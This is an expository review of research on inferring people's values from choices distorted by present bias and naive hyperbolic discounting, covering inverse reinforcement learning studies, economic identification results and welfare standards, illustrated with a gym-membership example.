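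A more basic difficulty is that the agent is invented, so there is no fact about what it prefers, and human opinion is the only standard of correctness. People also bring their own views about doughnuts and vegetarian food, which the model's uniform priors leave out. Agreement between the model and people shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about each other, but not that either is right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

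### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A researcher who assumes the wrong bias can do as badly as one who assumes no bias. A graduate student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline after several late nights because the student misjudged how long the work would take. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that a researcher who modeled this student as a hyperbolic discounter might infer that the student enjoys the late nights. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

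Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, the part of the model that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. Once the network imitates the agent's planning, they hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until it reproduces the agent's behaviour on a new map. This can't work without some further assumption, because a flexible enough planner can explain any behaviour with any rewards. They tried two:

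- For some maps, the researcher already knows the rewards, and trains the planner on those.
- The researcher knows no rewards but assumes that the agent plans fairly well. The network starts out as a good planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

All the agents were simulated, on random grids of 14 by 14 squares with seven rewards. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measuring what share of the best possible true reward this achieved:

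| Percentage of the best possible reward | Naive agent | Naive agent with softmax error | Average over 12 kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.4 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to plan with softmax error | 74.4 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Network that learned the bias, some rewards known | 91.1 | 98.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that learned the bias, no rewards known | 87.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
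| Exact planner, near-optimal agent assumed | 96.1 | 47.7 | 71.9 |

For a naive agent that makes no errors, the best method was an exact planner that ignored naivety. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimal behaviour can work so well here because an agent that ends up on the best square reveals where that square is, whatever route it took, and the score depends mostly on finding that square. A naive agent on these grids probably meets few temptations strong enough to stop it. The gym and the doughnut shop are harder cases because the agent never reaches what it values most.

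Adding error changes the order. The exact planner falls to 47.7%, while the network that learned from known rewards reaches 98.5%. But that network had 7,000 examples in which the researcher already knew what the agent wanted, far more than anyone is likely to have for a real person. Without known rewards, learning the bias did no better for this agent than assuming softmax error. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning a bias was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner, and that for now methods will need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Better networks would reduce that loss, but methods would still need examples with known rewards or some substitute for them.

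### When biased choices reveal more

A bias can make an agent's choices more informative about its values. In the gym example, an agent without discounting either uses a membership or doesn't buy one, so we learn only whether b is above or below 17. A naive agent can do three things, and each points to a different range of b. If b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, watching the naive agent gives 1.33 bits of information about b on average, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The sophisticated agent gives 1.00 and the agent without discounting 0.86. With the same k, we learn at least as much from the naive agent as from the sophisticated one under any prior, because both agents' choices show whether b is above 32, but only the naive agent's also show whether it is above 27.

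Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect for many kinds of bias. They started from the Bellman update, the standard equation for calculating a state's value from its reward and the values of the states that can follow. They changed one part of it at a time to produce agents that were noisy, too optimistic, short-sighted, or sure that they controlled chance events. They simulated these agents in small random decision problems with 64 possible sets of rewards, and had an observer who knew the bias infer the rewards from up to 30 steps of behaviour. With enough data, every bias except one modelled on loss aversion had some setting at which the agent's behaviour revealed more about the rewards than optimal behaviour did.

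Their driving example shows how this happens. A driver has to merge between two cars, and an observer tries to work out which of four possible sets of rewards the driver has, and so how much they care about speed. A driver who looks seven steps ahead merges much the same way whatever their rewards, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who looks only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges normally. Watching this driver gives the observer about one bit of information, enough to narrow the four possibilities to two.

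All this depends on the observer knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume softmax error instead, the inferences were so poor that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior was sometimes better, as it was with the error-only model of the gym. An approximately correct model did much better. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still inferred more accurately than one who assumed softmax error, and so did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

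In the gym example, a small error in the assumed k need not rule out the true value of b, but a larger one can. If the true k is 1 and a researcher assumes 1.2, an unused membership implies that b is between 28.1 and 35.2, which includes the true value of 30. If the researcher assumes 2, the range starts at 31.7, above the true value. Softmax error would make the limits of these ranges less sharp, but the estimate would still be too high.

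Chan and colleagues did not test a naive agent as defined here. Their "hyperbolic" agent divides the value of the future by an amount that grows with that value, instead of with the delay, and it follows a single policy without abandoning any plans. Their general argument, that a bias helps an observer when it makes agents with different values behave differently, still applies to naive agents, since naivety does that in the gym. They also suggest asking people to act short-sightedly on purpose when showing a robot what they want. Their results come only from simulations, and it is not obvious that people could fake a bias accurately enough for this to work.

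### Harm from a mistaken helper

A mistaken inference does more damage if someone acts on it. An assistant using the error-only model of the gym would conclude that the agent doesn't care about exercise and advise it not to buy another membership. If b is 30, this advice saves the agent 1 unit each time, whereas getting it to the gym would have given it an undiscounted total of 13.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, gives a similar warning using a different kind of agent, one with two sets of rewards. Its impulsive system gets 1 from a doughnut and 0 from a kale smoothie, while its deliberate system gets −1 from the doughnut and 1 from the kale. The deliberate system makes the choice, but overruling the impulsive system carries a penalty of ψ times the reward that system gives up. For a snack now, kale is worth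 1 − ψ and the doughnut is worth −1, so the agent picks kale only if ψ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, the penalty shrinks more than the deliberate system's rewards do, because the impulsive system discounts more steeply. With daily discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, the agent chooses kale for tomorrow if ψ is at most 3.3. An agent with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow, much as a hyperbolic discounter would.

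Peysakhovich put such an agent, with ψ = 5, on a grid with one doughnut and one smoothie, and simulated 50 routes from every starting square. The agent eats the doughnut when it starts nearby, so a model of a rational agent can explain the data only by giving the doughnut a positive reward. The sign of that reward is wrong, even though the model had the correct discount rates and plenty of data. A designer who relied on this model would offer the agent a doughnut rather than nothing, which would make the deliberate system worse off. Fitting a model of the right kind of agent correctly showed that only the impulsive system likes doughnuts.

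Peysakhovich did not simulate any help, so the claim that it would do harm is an argument from the inferred rewards. The argument also assumes that the deliberate system's rewards are the ones that count. The same mechanism applies to the naive agent. If the agent often gives in when a temptation is near, many of its choices favor the tempting option, and a model that leaves out temptation can only attribute those choices to the agent's values.

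### Inferring the discount function

The same method can also be used in reverse, to infer the discount function when the rewards are known. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, using the moments when an agent switches from one action to another. The agent must value both actions equally at such a moment, so the researchers look for the discount function that makes the two values as close as possible at every observed switch.

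They tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent decides whether to spend its income or invest it at a varying interest rate. In the other, it moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. In both tasks, the search found parameters close to those that generated the data, even after they added noise to the switching times.

This agent is not naive, because it never abandons a plan. Its discounting comes from an unknown risk that everything will end, so it becomes more patient as time passes, like the agent in Sozou's model. On the line it first goes to the small reward and later leaves for the large one, which was its best policy from the start. A naive agent changes its mind in the other direction, from the large reward to the small one. Schultheis and colleagues nevertheless call their agent's switches preference reversals. If someone applied the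 method to a naive person, it would try to explain the person's choices by falling risk, and the parameters it returned would not describe that person's discounting.

The tasks have no fixed end date, so Schultheis and colleagues can't use the curve 1/(1 + kt), whose weights add up to infinity. They instead use hyperbolic curves that fall faster at long delays. Economists also study how to recover discount functions from observed choices. For example, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats the choices as a game between a person's selves at different dates.

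### Recent work

Newer methods have moved towards modelling limits on planning, and some use data from people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer rewards together with how far ahead a person looks, and allow this distance to change with the situation. They used two computer games, one about crossing a road (52 players) and one about overtaking on a motorway (47 players). Their method first learns one set of rewards and several planners that look different distances ahead, then learns which planners best match the players in each situation. On unseen rounds, it correctly predicted 65% of actions in the first game and 72% in the second, while a standard method with unlimited foresight correctly predicted 55% and 63%.

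This clearly improves prediction, but not necessarily our knowledge of what the players wanted. Kim and colleagues report that the rewards they inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come from a better account of planning. Evans and colleagues had made the general point with the example of a smoker who wants to quit, where a model can predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The games also unfold over seconds, which has little to do with whether someone will keep a resolution next week. On the motorway, the planners gave explicit weight to between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds of future reward.

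*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers language models' values from their choices. Its model combines a fixed discount factor with random error, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a probability ω that the agent plans only one step ahead on any given decision. One-step planning can produce the same choices as naivety. If the agent plans fully on the day it buys a gym membership but considers only the immediate effort the next day, it buys the membership and then skips the gym. Without other errors, this happens with probability (1 − ω)ω, which is never more than a quarter, while an error-free naive agent with a benefit of 30 does it every time. A record of several memberships would therefore distinguish the two kinds of agent.

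Neither of these methods uses a hyperbolic discount function or an agent that mispredicts its own choices. Such agents are hard to build into value inference partly because of the computation required. Each guess about an agent's values requires solving its planning problem again, and Evans and colleagues could try every combination only because their grid was small. Peysakhovich found that methods that improve a guess step by step got stuck on very poor answers, even in a problem with only one doughnut and one smoothie.

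Another limitation is that this approach leaves out learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists Evans and colleagues among those who model human error but assume that a person's policy never changes. A naive agent keeps changing its plans, but its policy is fixed in this sense because it re-plans by the same rule every time. Real people may change the rule as they learn. If a gym member slowly realises how rarely they go and stops buying memberships, anyone using a fixed-policy model has to treat the change as error, or as a sign that the member never wanted to exercise very much.

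Researchers also need a better test than human opinion or the prediction of further choices. The experiments on tedious work suggest one, because the experimenter sets part of the participants' utilities by choosing the wage. An experimenter could give the inference method only the amounts of work people planned and did, then check whether it recovers their wages.

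## What choices cannot reveal about values and biases

Many combinations of values and impatience could explain an unused gym membership. If joining costs 1 and exercising costs 16, an error-free naive agent that joins and then skips the gym could place the benefit of exercising, b, at 23.3 to 24 if its discount rate k is 0.5, 27 to 32 if k is 1, or 31.7 to 48 if k is 2.

More data can separate b from k. Suppose the agent chooses by softmax with α = 1, and we watch it so often that we learn exactly how likely it is to take each action. Once it has joined, it exercises 27% of the time, so it must value exercising 1 unit less than going home. That gives b/(1 + k) − 16 = −1, or b = 15(1 + k), which still leaves many possibilities:

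| k | b | Value of joining | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5 | −0.42 | 40% |
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 45 | 2.67 | 94% |

How often the agent joins then picks out one row. (These figures use Skalse and Abate's version of softmax choice, in which the agent expects to make no errors later. Evans and colleagues' version gave 68% for the middle row.)

This works only because we already know the two costs, the shape of the discount curve, α, and that the agent is naive. If we did not know α, we would have three unknowns and only two frequencies to determine them. Without knowing the two costs, we could not work out the agent's utilities even if we knew k exactly.

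### Three people who behave alike

Ada is the naive agent from the gym example. Ben and Cleo are also naive, with k = 1 and α = 1, but their utilities are different:

| | Joining | Exercising | Benefit a day later | Going home from the gym | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 | join and exercise |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | join but don't exercise |
| Cleo | 13 | −44 | 30 | −28 | don't join |

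Ben likes being a member, doesn't mind the effort of exercise, and feels slightly worse the next day. Cleo loves joining but dreads turning up, which lowers her utility by 28 whether or not she then exercises.

On day 0, all three value joining at 1 and staying away at 0. (Cleo gets 13 from joining, and the better of her two options for the next day is worth −44/2 + 30/3 = −12.) On day 1, all three value exercising at 1 less than going home. So they all join 73% of the time and, once they have joined, exercise 27% of the time. No amount of data on these two choices could tell the three apart.

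Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. Softmax choice depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Two sets of utilities therefore produce the same naive behaviour exactly when each state s has a number Φ(s) such that

Q_N2(s, a) = Q_N1(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action a

Skalse and Abate call such a change of utilities naive potential shaping. Between Ada and Cleo, Φ is 28 at the gym and 0 everywhere else. Every choice of Φ corresponds to some set of utilities, which we can find by working backwards from the end. To turn Ada into Ben, for example, we first lower the benefit by 32. We then raise the utility of exercising by 32/2 = 16 to keep the day-1 choice the same. Finally, we raise the utility of joining by 2, because on day 0 Ada expects to gain 2 from the next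 day and Ben expects to gain nothing.

An exponential discounter's utilities are ambiguous in a similar way, but this doesn't matter if we judge the agent's options by its own discount function, since the best policy stays the same. It matters when we want to know what would be best under a different discount function. We often want to know this about naive agents, because long-run utility gives full weight to future utilities that the agent discounts.

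Cleo illustrates the proof. Compared with Ada, she gets 14 more utility for joining and 28 less a day later. With k = 1 these differences cancel, but without discounting they leave her 14 worse off, so joining and exercising is worth −1 to her and 13 to Ada. We can do the same with other choices by adding x to the utility of entering a state and subtracting x/d(1) from the utility of everything the agent can do there. Under a discount function with a different d(1), the two changes no longer cancel, and a large enough x changes which policy is best.

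Skalse and Abate's theorem needs these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and an upper limit on the number of steps.
- The agent chooses by softmax, and we know its policy, its discount function and α exactly.
- The agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state other than the end.
- The second discount function gives a different weight to utility one step ahead.

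Nearly all environments with a limited number of steps meet the third condition. For any set of utilities, another set then produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with the second function's γ, which can be 1. This is also true of sophisticated and precommitted agents.

For discount functions that agree one step ahead but differ later, such as 1/(1 + t) and 0.5^t, Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem arises in some environments. The gym is one of them. With γ = 0.5, the best policy is not to join given Ada's utilities, and to join given Ben's.

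We can't even tell from Ada's and Ben's behaviour whether either of them abandoned a plan. On day 0, Ada plans to exercise and Ben plans not to. Both go home the next day, but only Ada has changed her mind. An exponential discounter with Ben's utilities would also join and then stay away. The earlier conclusion that no error-free exponential discounter does this assumed that joining has a cost.

### How to tell them apart

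The theorem guarantees that a troublesome alternative exists, but the alternative may be far-fetched. Few people enjoy signing up as much as Cleo, so a researcher can reasonably give her utilities a low prior probability. But behaviour in this environment can never change that judgement. If Ada's utilities start a hundred times as probable as Cleo's, they will still be a hundred times as probable after a thousand memberships. The Bayesian calculation for the gym gave a definite answer because it fixed the costs at 1 and 16 beforehand, and with those costs only b = 30 produces the observed frequencies. Fixing the costs is sensible if we have independent evidence about them, such as the price of a membership, but the conclusion is only as reliable as that evidence.

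Watching the same people in other environments helps more. Naive potential shaping depends on which actions lead where and how long they take, so utilities that are indistinguishable in one arrangement may not be in another. Suppose we also offer a membership that starts a day later, and ask existing members to make a binding choice, a day before they come to the gym, between exercising there and going home without exercising:

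| Probability that the person | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| joins, with the visit a day later | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| exercises once at the gym | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| joins, with the visit two days later | 76% | 73% | 99.7% |
| chooses a day ahead to exercise | 88% | 34% | 88% |

The longer wait distinguishes Cleo from the others because it makes her discount her dread of turning up more heavily, while her pleasure in joining stays immediate. The advance choice distinguishes Ben from Ada. The experiments on tedious work also compared choices for today with choices for a later day. But the calculation assumes that utilities stay the same when the arrangement changes, and that we still know the discount function and α.

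People who are still learning can also reveal more than people who have settled into a routine. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe an agent that presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. If the fruit is random regardless of the button, a settled agent's presses show nothing about which fruit it prefers. But if a new agent gets an apple and presses the same button again because it thinks the button produced the apple, it probably likes apples.

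Giles and Chan then built a small environment with four possible sets of utilities, chosen so that a settled softmax agent would behave identically under all of them, which meant that watching it gave no information about which set was right. Watching an agent learn over 500 attempts identified the right utilities almost with certainty when its choices were not too noisy. But the observer has to allow for the learning. In a larger simulation with 25 possible sets of utilities, observers who assumed that a learner was settled raised the probability of the right set only slightly above the initial 4%. These agents were simulated exponential discounters, so the method still needs testing on naive hyperbolic discounters.

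We could also ask Ben and Cleo. Ben would tell us that he feels worse the day after exercising, and Cleo that she hates turning up. Honest, accurate answers would settle the matter, but people often misremember gym visits, and their memories of how the visits felt may be no more accurate.

### Assuming the wrong discount function

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows the agent's discount function. In practice they have to estimate it, and a small error can greatly change the values they infer. Suppose someone is only just willing to spend 1 unit of effort today for a benefit a year from now. A researcher who assumes exponential discounting with a daily discount factor γ of 0.99 will infer that the benefit is worth about 39 units. With a γ of 0.98, the inferred benefit is about 1,600. If the person really discounts hyperbolically, with the same weight of 0.99 on tomorrow, the true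 benefit is only about 4.7.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that researchers usually try to reduce errors in their behavioural models, by adding detail or learning the models from data, without knowing how much error they can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses that question, including for errors in parameters such as the discount rate. It concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred utilities.

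This is compatible with the more encouraging simulations by Chan and colleagues, in which an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did quite well. The theorem is about how large errors can get in the worst cases, while the simulations average over many cases. The length of the delay also matters. In the gym example, where everything happens within two days, assuming a k of 1.2 instead of 1 still left the true benefit within the inferred range. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the general case, in which the researcher assumes one discount function and the agent uses another.

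### Choices that no consistent agent would make

If we know something about an agent's utilities, a single decision can reveal a bias. For example, in O'Donoghue and Rabin's task, with rewards of 1, 8 and 0 and immediate costs of 0, 5 and 1 over three weeks, a naive agent with β = 1/2 does the task in week 3 instead of week 1. We can recognise this as a mistake if we know only that week 1 has a reward and no cost, and week 3 has a cost and no reward. We don't need to know how the agent discounts or how large the payoffs are.

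O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that an agent with consistent preferences never makes such a dominated choice, even if it discounts different periods by different amounts. They also show that for every β below 1, some tasks lead a naive agent to make one, and some lead a sophisticated agent to make one. A sophisticated agent does so to avoid a worse outcome. Suppose that acting in week 1, 2 or 3 brings an immediate reward of 0, 5 or 1 respectively, and a later cost of 1, 8 or 0. The agent would most like to wait until week 3, but it foresees that it would act in week 2, for a reward of 5 and a later cost of 8. It therefore acts in week 1, for no reward and a later cost of 1.

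Together, the two tasks distinguish all three kinds of agent:

| | Consistent | Sophisticated, β = 1/2 | Naive, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 1, 8, 0; immediate costs 0, 5, 1 | week 2 | week 1 | week 3 |
| Immediate rewards 0, 5, 1; costs 1, 8, 0 | week 3 | week 1 | week 2 |

Removing an option that the agent doesn't use can also expose a bias, because removing such an option never changes a consistent agent's choice. If we rule out week 2 in the first task, the naive agent acts in week 1 instead of week 3. Week 2 affected its choice only because it wrongly expected to act then.

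O'Donoghue and Rabin call such choices "smoking guns" and point out that, unlike paying for commitment, they can reveal naive agents as well as sophisticated ones. But these choices don't measure the bias precisely. If we know the payoffs in the first task, acting in week 3 shows only that a naive agent's β is below 5/9. The choice is also evidence of bias only if the agent knew the payoffs in advance. A consistent person might skip week 1 because week 2 looked better, then put the task off until week 3 because the cost in week 2 had unexpectedly risen.

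### When people finish a task

Researchers often know when people paid a fine or filed a form, but not how burdensome doing so would have been on each day. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack ask what researchers can learn about present bias from such records. Some earlier researchers had treated finishing close to a deadline as a sign of present bias.

Suppose everyone must file a form within two weeks, and half of them file in the first week. People with or without present bias could produce this record. They may have no present bias, with filing taking either 1 or 3 units of effort each week, with equal probability. They expect to need 2 units if they wait, so they file in the first week if it takes 1 unit and wait if it takes 3. Or they may have β = 1/2, with filing taking either 1 or 5 units, again with equal probability. They expect to need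 3 units if they wait, but discount this to 1.5, so they also file in the first week if it takes 1 unit and wait otherwise.

Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. It persists even if the researcher knows the exact probability that the person will finish in each period, and knows that the payoff from finishing always comes from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the model predicts only that people become no less likely to finish as the deadline approaches. Any record that fits this pattern is compatible with every β and δ, whether the person is fully naive or fully sophisticated, given a suitable distribution of payoffs.

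One example is a parking fine due within thirty days. A consistent person and a sophisticated person with β = 0.8 have different distributions of costs, but their daily probabilities of paying never differ by more than half a percentage point. Both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they have not already paid.

Assuming a particular distribution produces an estimate, but the estimate may come mostly from the assumption. In another example, the person has no present bias and payoffs are uniformly distributed. The researcher knows δ, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and the exact probabilities of finishing in each of five periods, but has to guess the type of distribution:

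| Assumed distribution of payoffs | Estimated β, assuming naivety |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

The normal distribution fits the data almost as well as the true distribution, so the researcher would have little reason to suspect an error. An estimate of 0.82 is also close to the estimates from the experiments on tedious work. Those experiments are more convincing because the experimenters varied the wage and asked the same people about the same work at different times.

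It would help to know how much people would pay at each stage to be relieved of the task. As the remaining days run out, the value of waiting should fall quickly for someone who waits because a better day may come, and more slowly for someone who waits out of impatience. But with the same uniform payoffs and a sophisticated agent, five periods of this data are still almost useless for estimating β. Twenty periods are enough to estimate it well, provided the researcher already knows δ.

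### People with different prospects

Economists can also separate impatience from values by comparing people whose circumstances today are alike but whose prospects differ. If two people would get the same immediate utility from each option, any difference in what they choose must come from how they weigh the future. This method relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects prospects but not present utility. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) shows that, for exponential discounters, choices combined with such restrictions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set of values.

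Fang and Wang (2009), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, extended this approach to people who may be present-biased and naive. They applied it to women's decisions about having mammograms and reported preliminary evidence of both present bias and naivety. In the version published in 2015, they claimed that exclusion restrictions "generically" identify the model, which readers would normally take to mean that the data determine the parameters except in a few special cases.

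Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, object that Fang and Wang's definition of "generic" does not guarantee that the data determine the model's parameters. They give two examples that meet the definition, one in which the data always determine the parameters and one in which they never do. They also find the proof of Fang and Wang's proposition incorrect and incomplete, and conclude that the proposition has no implications for whether the model is identified.

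This objection removes a guarantee, but the mammography estimates could still be right, and some exclusion restrictions could still work. Economists have since found conditions under which such restrictions identify β and δ for sophisticated people. Identification is harder for partially naive people, because the data must also determine β′, which affects choices only through what people expect themselves to do later.

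### Values or mistakes?

All these methods assume something about how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot learn this from behaviour alone, even if we prefer simple explanations. Their argument goes like this:

1. An agent's behaviour comes from its utilities and its planner. The planner is whatever turns utilities into actions, and it includes all the agent's biases.
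2. At best, watching behaviour reveals the agent's whole policy, which is what it would do in every state.
3. For any utilities at all, some planner produces that policy. One such planner ignores the utilities and simply follows the policy. So the policy rules out no utilities.
4. We might hope that the true explanation is the simplest, meaning that the shortest computer program can describe it. But any planner and utilities that produce the policy are also a description of the policy, so they can't be much simpler than it is.
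5. Some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy itself.
6. Every sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, with the opposite utilities and a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given.
7. To infer values, we therefore have to assume something about people's values or their mistakes that observation alone can't supply.

Here are five explanations of an error-free agent that joins a gym and then goes home:

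| Explanation | Utilities | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | joining −1, exercise −16, benefit 30 | starts the plan that looks best |
| No mistakes | 1 for whatever it does, 0 for anything else | takes the best immediate option |
| Always wrong | −1 for whatever it does, 0 for anything else | takes the worst immediate option |
| Indifferent | all zero | joins and goes home regardless |
| Mirror image | joining 1, exercise 16, benefit −30 | starts the plan that looks worst |

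An agent that starts the worst plan under one set of utilities makes the same choices as an agent that starts the best plan under the opposite utilities. We can't tell them apart by observing for longer or rearranging the gym. Postponing the visit separated Ada from Cleo because we assumed that both were naive planners. If we also have to infer how each agent plans, that test is no longer enough.

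The fourth and fifth steps apply even when a naive model accounts for thousands of choices with a few numbers, because the absurd explanations can reuse that model instead of listing the choices. A program for the "no mistakes" explanation can run the naive model to find out what the agent will do, then assign a utility of 1 to that. This program is only a few instructions longer than the naive model. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones.

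In practice, an assistant might act on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some utility function compatible with that behaviour.

### How strong the argument is

The argument's weakest point is its measure of simplicity, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the true planner and utilities could have the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim only that their results hold in "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. But choosing a language because it gives naive hyperbolic discounters short descriptions would assume in advance that the agent is one.

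A second reply is that we can learn how people plan from cases where we know what they want, as Shah and colleagues did with simulated agents. This is a good method, but it requires someone to supply those values and to assume that people plan the same way when their values are unknown. Shah and colleagues' other method rules out the "always wrong" planner by assuming, rather than observing, that the agent plans fairly well.

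Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to derive the missing assumption from evolution. The approach would assume that human biases were good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced with limited brainpower, and use that to work out which planners to expect. The two also argue that it would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, which they certainly do not.

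People also seem to infer each other's values easily. Many of those who saw Alice walk into the doughnut shop explained it as temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about who is being irrational, and take this as evidence that people share assumptions that the behaviour itself does not contain. If so, researchers could try to write those assumptions down, as Armstrong and Mindermann go on to propose.

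Asking people what they want is very useful if we assume that they usually mean what they say. Without that assumption, the argument still applies, because an answer is another piece of behaviour and the mirror-image planner could reverse it too.

Armstrong and Mindermann are right that some assumption is necessary, but their argument does not show that it has to be strong or controversial. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people do not systematically choose the worst plan available. However, such mild assumptions rule out only the absurd explanations. They don't help us distinguish Ada, who wants to exercise but gives in to the temptation to skip it, from Ben, who likes being a member and would rather not exercise. To distinguish them, we need their advance choices or some independent knowledge of how exercise makes them feel.

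### Good predictions from the wrong values

Choosing whichever model predicts best can fail to avoid these problems, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a blog post on value inference. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues the goal, it may make two or three errors and score worse.

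Suppose a naive agent joins a gym for a 30-day month and never goes. A model that assumes they don't care about exercise gets the decision to join wrong but all 30 daily decisions right. A model that treats them as naive correctly predicts that they join, but also predicts four visits that never happen, so it gets only 27 of the 31 decisions right. The first model is more accurate, even if the member cares a great deal about exercise.

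Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer trying to infer how much a finished paper is worth to a person who has nine days to write it and does so on the last day. The burden of writing is set at 1 unit. One model allows only for random error. After six days of waiting, it gives a very high probability that the paper is worth less to the person than the burden of writing it. When the person writes the paper after all, the model treats the whole sequence as error, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that the person does not care about the paper. But both models assume that the work is equally burdensome every day. If the burden varied, as in Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person with consistent preferences who cared about the paper might also wait.

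More detailed predictions might expose the wrong model. For example, a student who enjoyed boring tasks for their own sake would probably not spend the most time on the topics in the exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this approach is reasonable but not guaranteed to work. They note that language models with no built-in grammatical structure have predicted the next word better than models built around it. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the person's values. For the gym member, a researcher could give more weight to the decision to join, and to any choices made in advance, than to another day at home. But deciding which predictions matter first requires some idea of what the person might value.

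The kind of data also matters, because naivety shows up when the same person makes a plan and later drops it. Steinhardt and Evans note that records usually cover many people for a short time each, or one part of a person's life, such as what they do online. A data set that covers thousands of people for one day each may include many people joining gyms and many members staying at home, but no one who is recorded both making a plan and dropping it.

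## Which of the agent's conflicting preferences should count

Even if we knew a naive agent's utilities and discount function exactly, we would still have to decide what is good for it, because it ranks the same outcomes differently on different days. Economists have proposed several standards for deciding this. Under most of them, buying a gym membership and not using it can count as a mistake, but they give different answers about whether the member should have exercised.

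### One gym visit, three verdicts

Suppose the gym also offers a long session, which takes 36 units of effort and brings a benefit of 54 the next day. The ordinary session still takes 16 and brings 30, joining costs 1, and k is 1. For someone who has joined, the value of each option depends on when they judge it:

| | Nine days ahead | One day ahead | At the gym | Without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
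| Long session | 1.31 | 0 | −9 | 18 |
| Ordinary session | 1.13 | 2 | −1 | 14 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The naive agent joins the gym the day before, planning an ordinary session, and then goes home. If it had to make a binding choice, it would choose the long session five or more days ahead and the ordinary session one to three days ahead, but at the gym it would choose to go home.

An experimenter could check these facts, but whether going home is bad for the agent is a different sort of question. The agent would choose each of the three options at some time, so its choices alone don't settle which is best for it. When it joins, it prefers the ordinary session. At the gym, it prefers to go home. The long session gives it the most long-run utility.

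### Long-run utility

According to Ericson and Laibson, economists who use long-run utility usually argue that it reflects the agent's persistent preferences. The agent gives extra weight to the effort of a Tuesday session only when Tuesday is close. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, Akerlof goes further and treats the extra weight as an illusion, in which today's costs are so salient that they seem larger than they are by the person's true preferences.

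But the agent at the gym is not obviously under an illusion. It knows, as it did the day before, that an ordinary session takes 16 units of effort and brings 30 units of benefit. Only the weights it gives them have changed, and anyone who calls the new weights a mistake has to say why. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased" because "bias" implies a mistake.

Long-run utility is also harder to define for a purely hyperbolic agent. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, we can set β to 1 and keep δ. The hyperbolic curve has no separate parameter for present bias, so we have to decide how much of the discounting to remove. The choice hardly matters in the gym example, where the long session ranks first under exponential discounting with any daily γ above 5/6, but it matters a great deal for pensions. A benefit forty years away keeps 67% of its weight if we discount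 by 1% a year, but only 13% if we discount by 5%.

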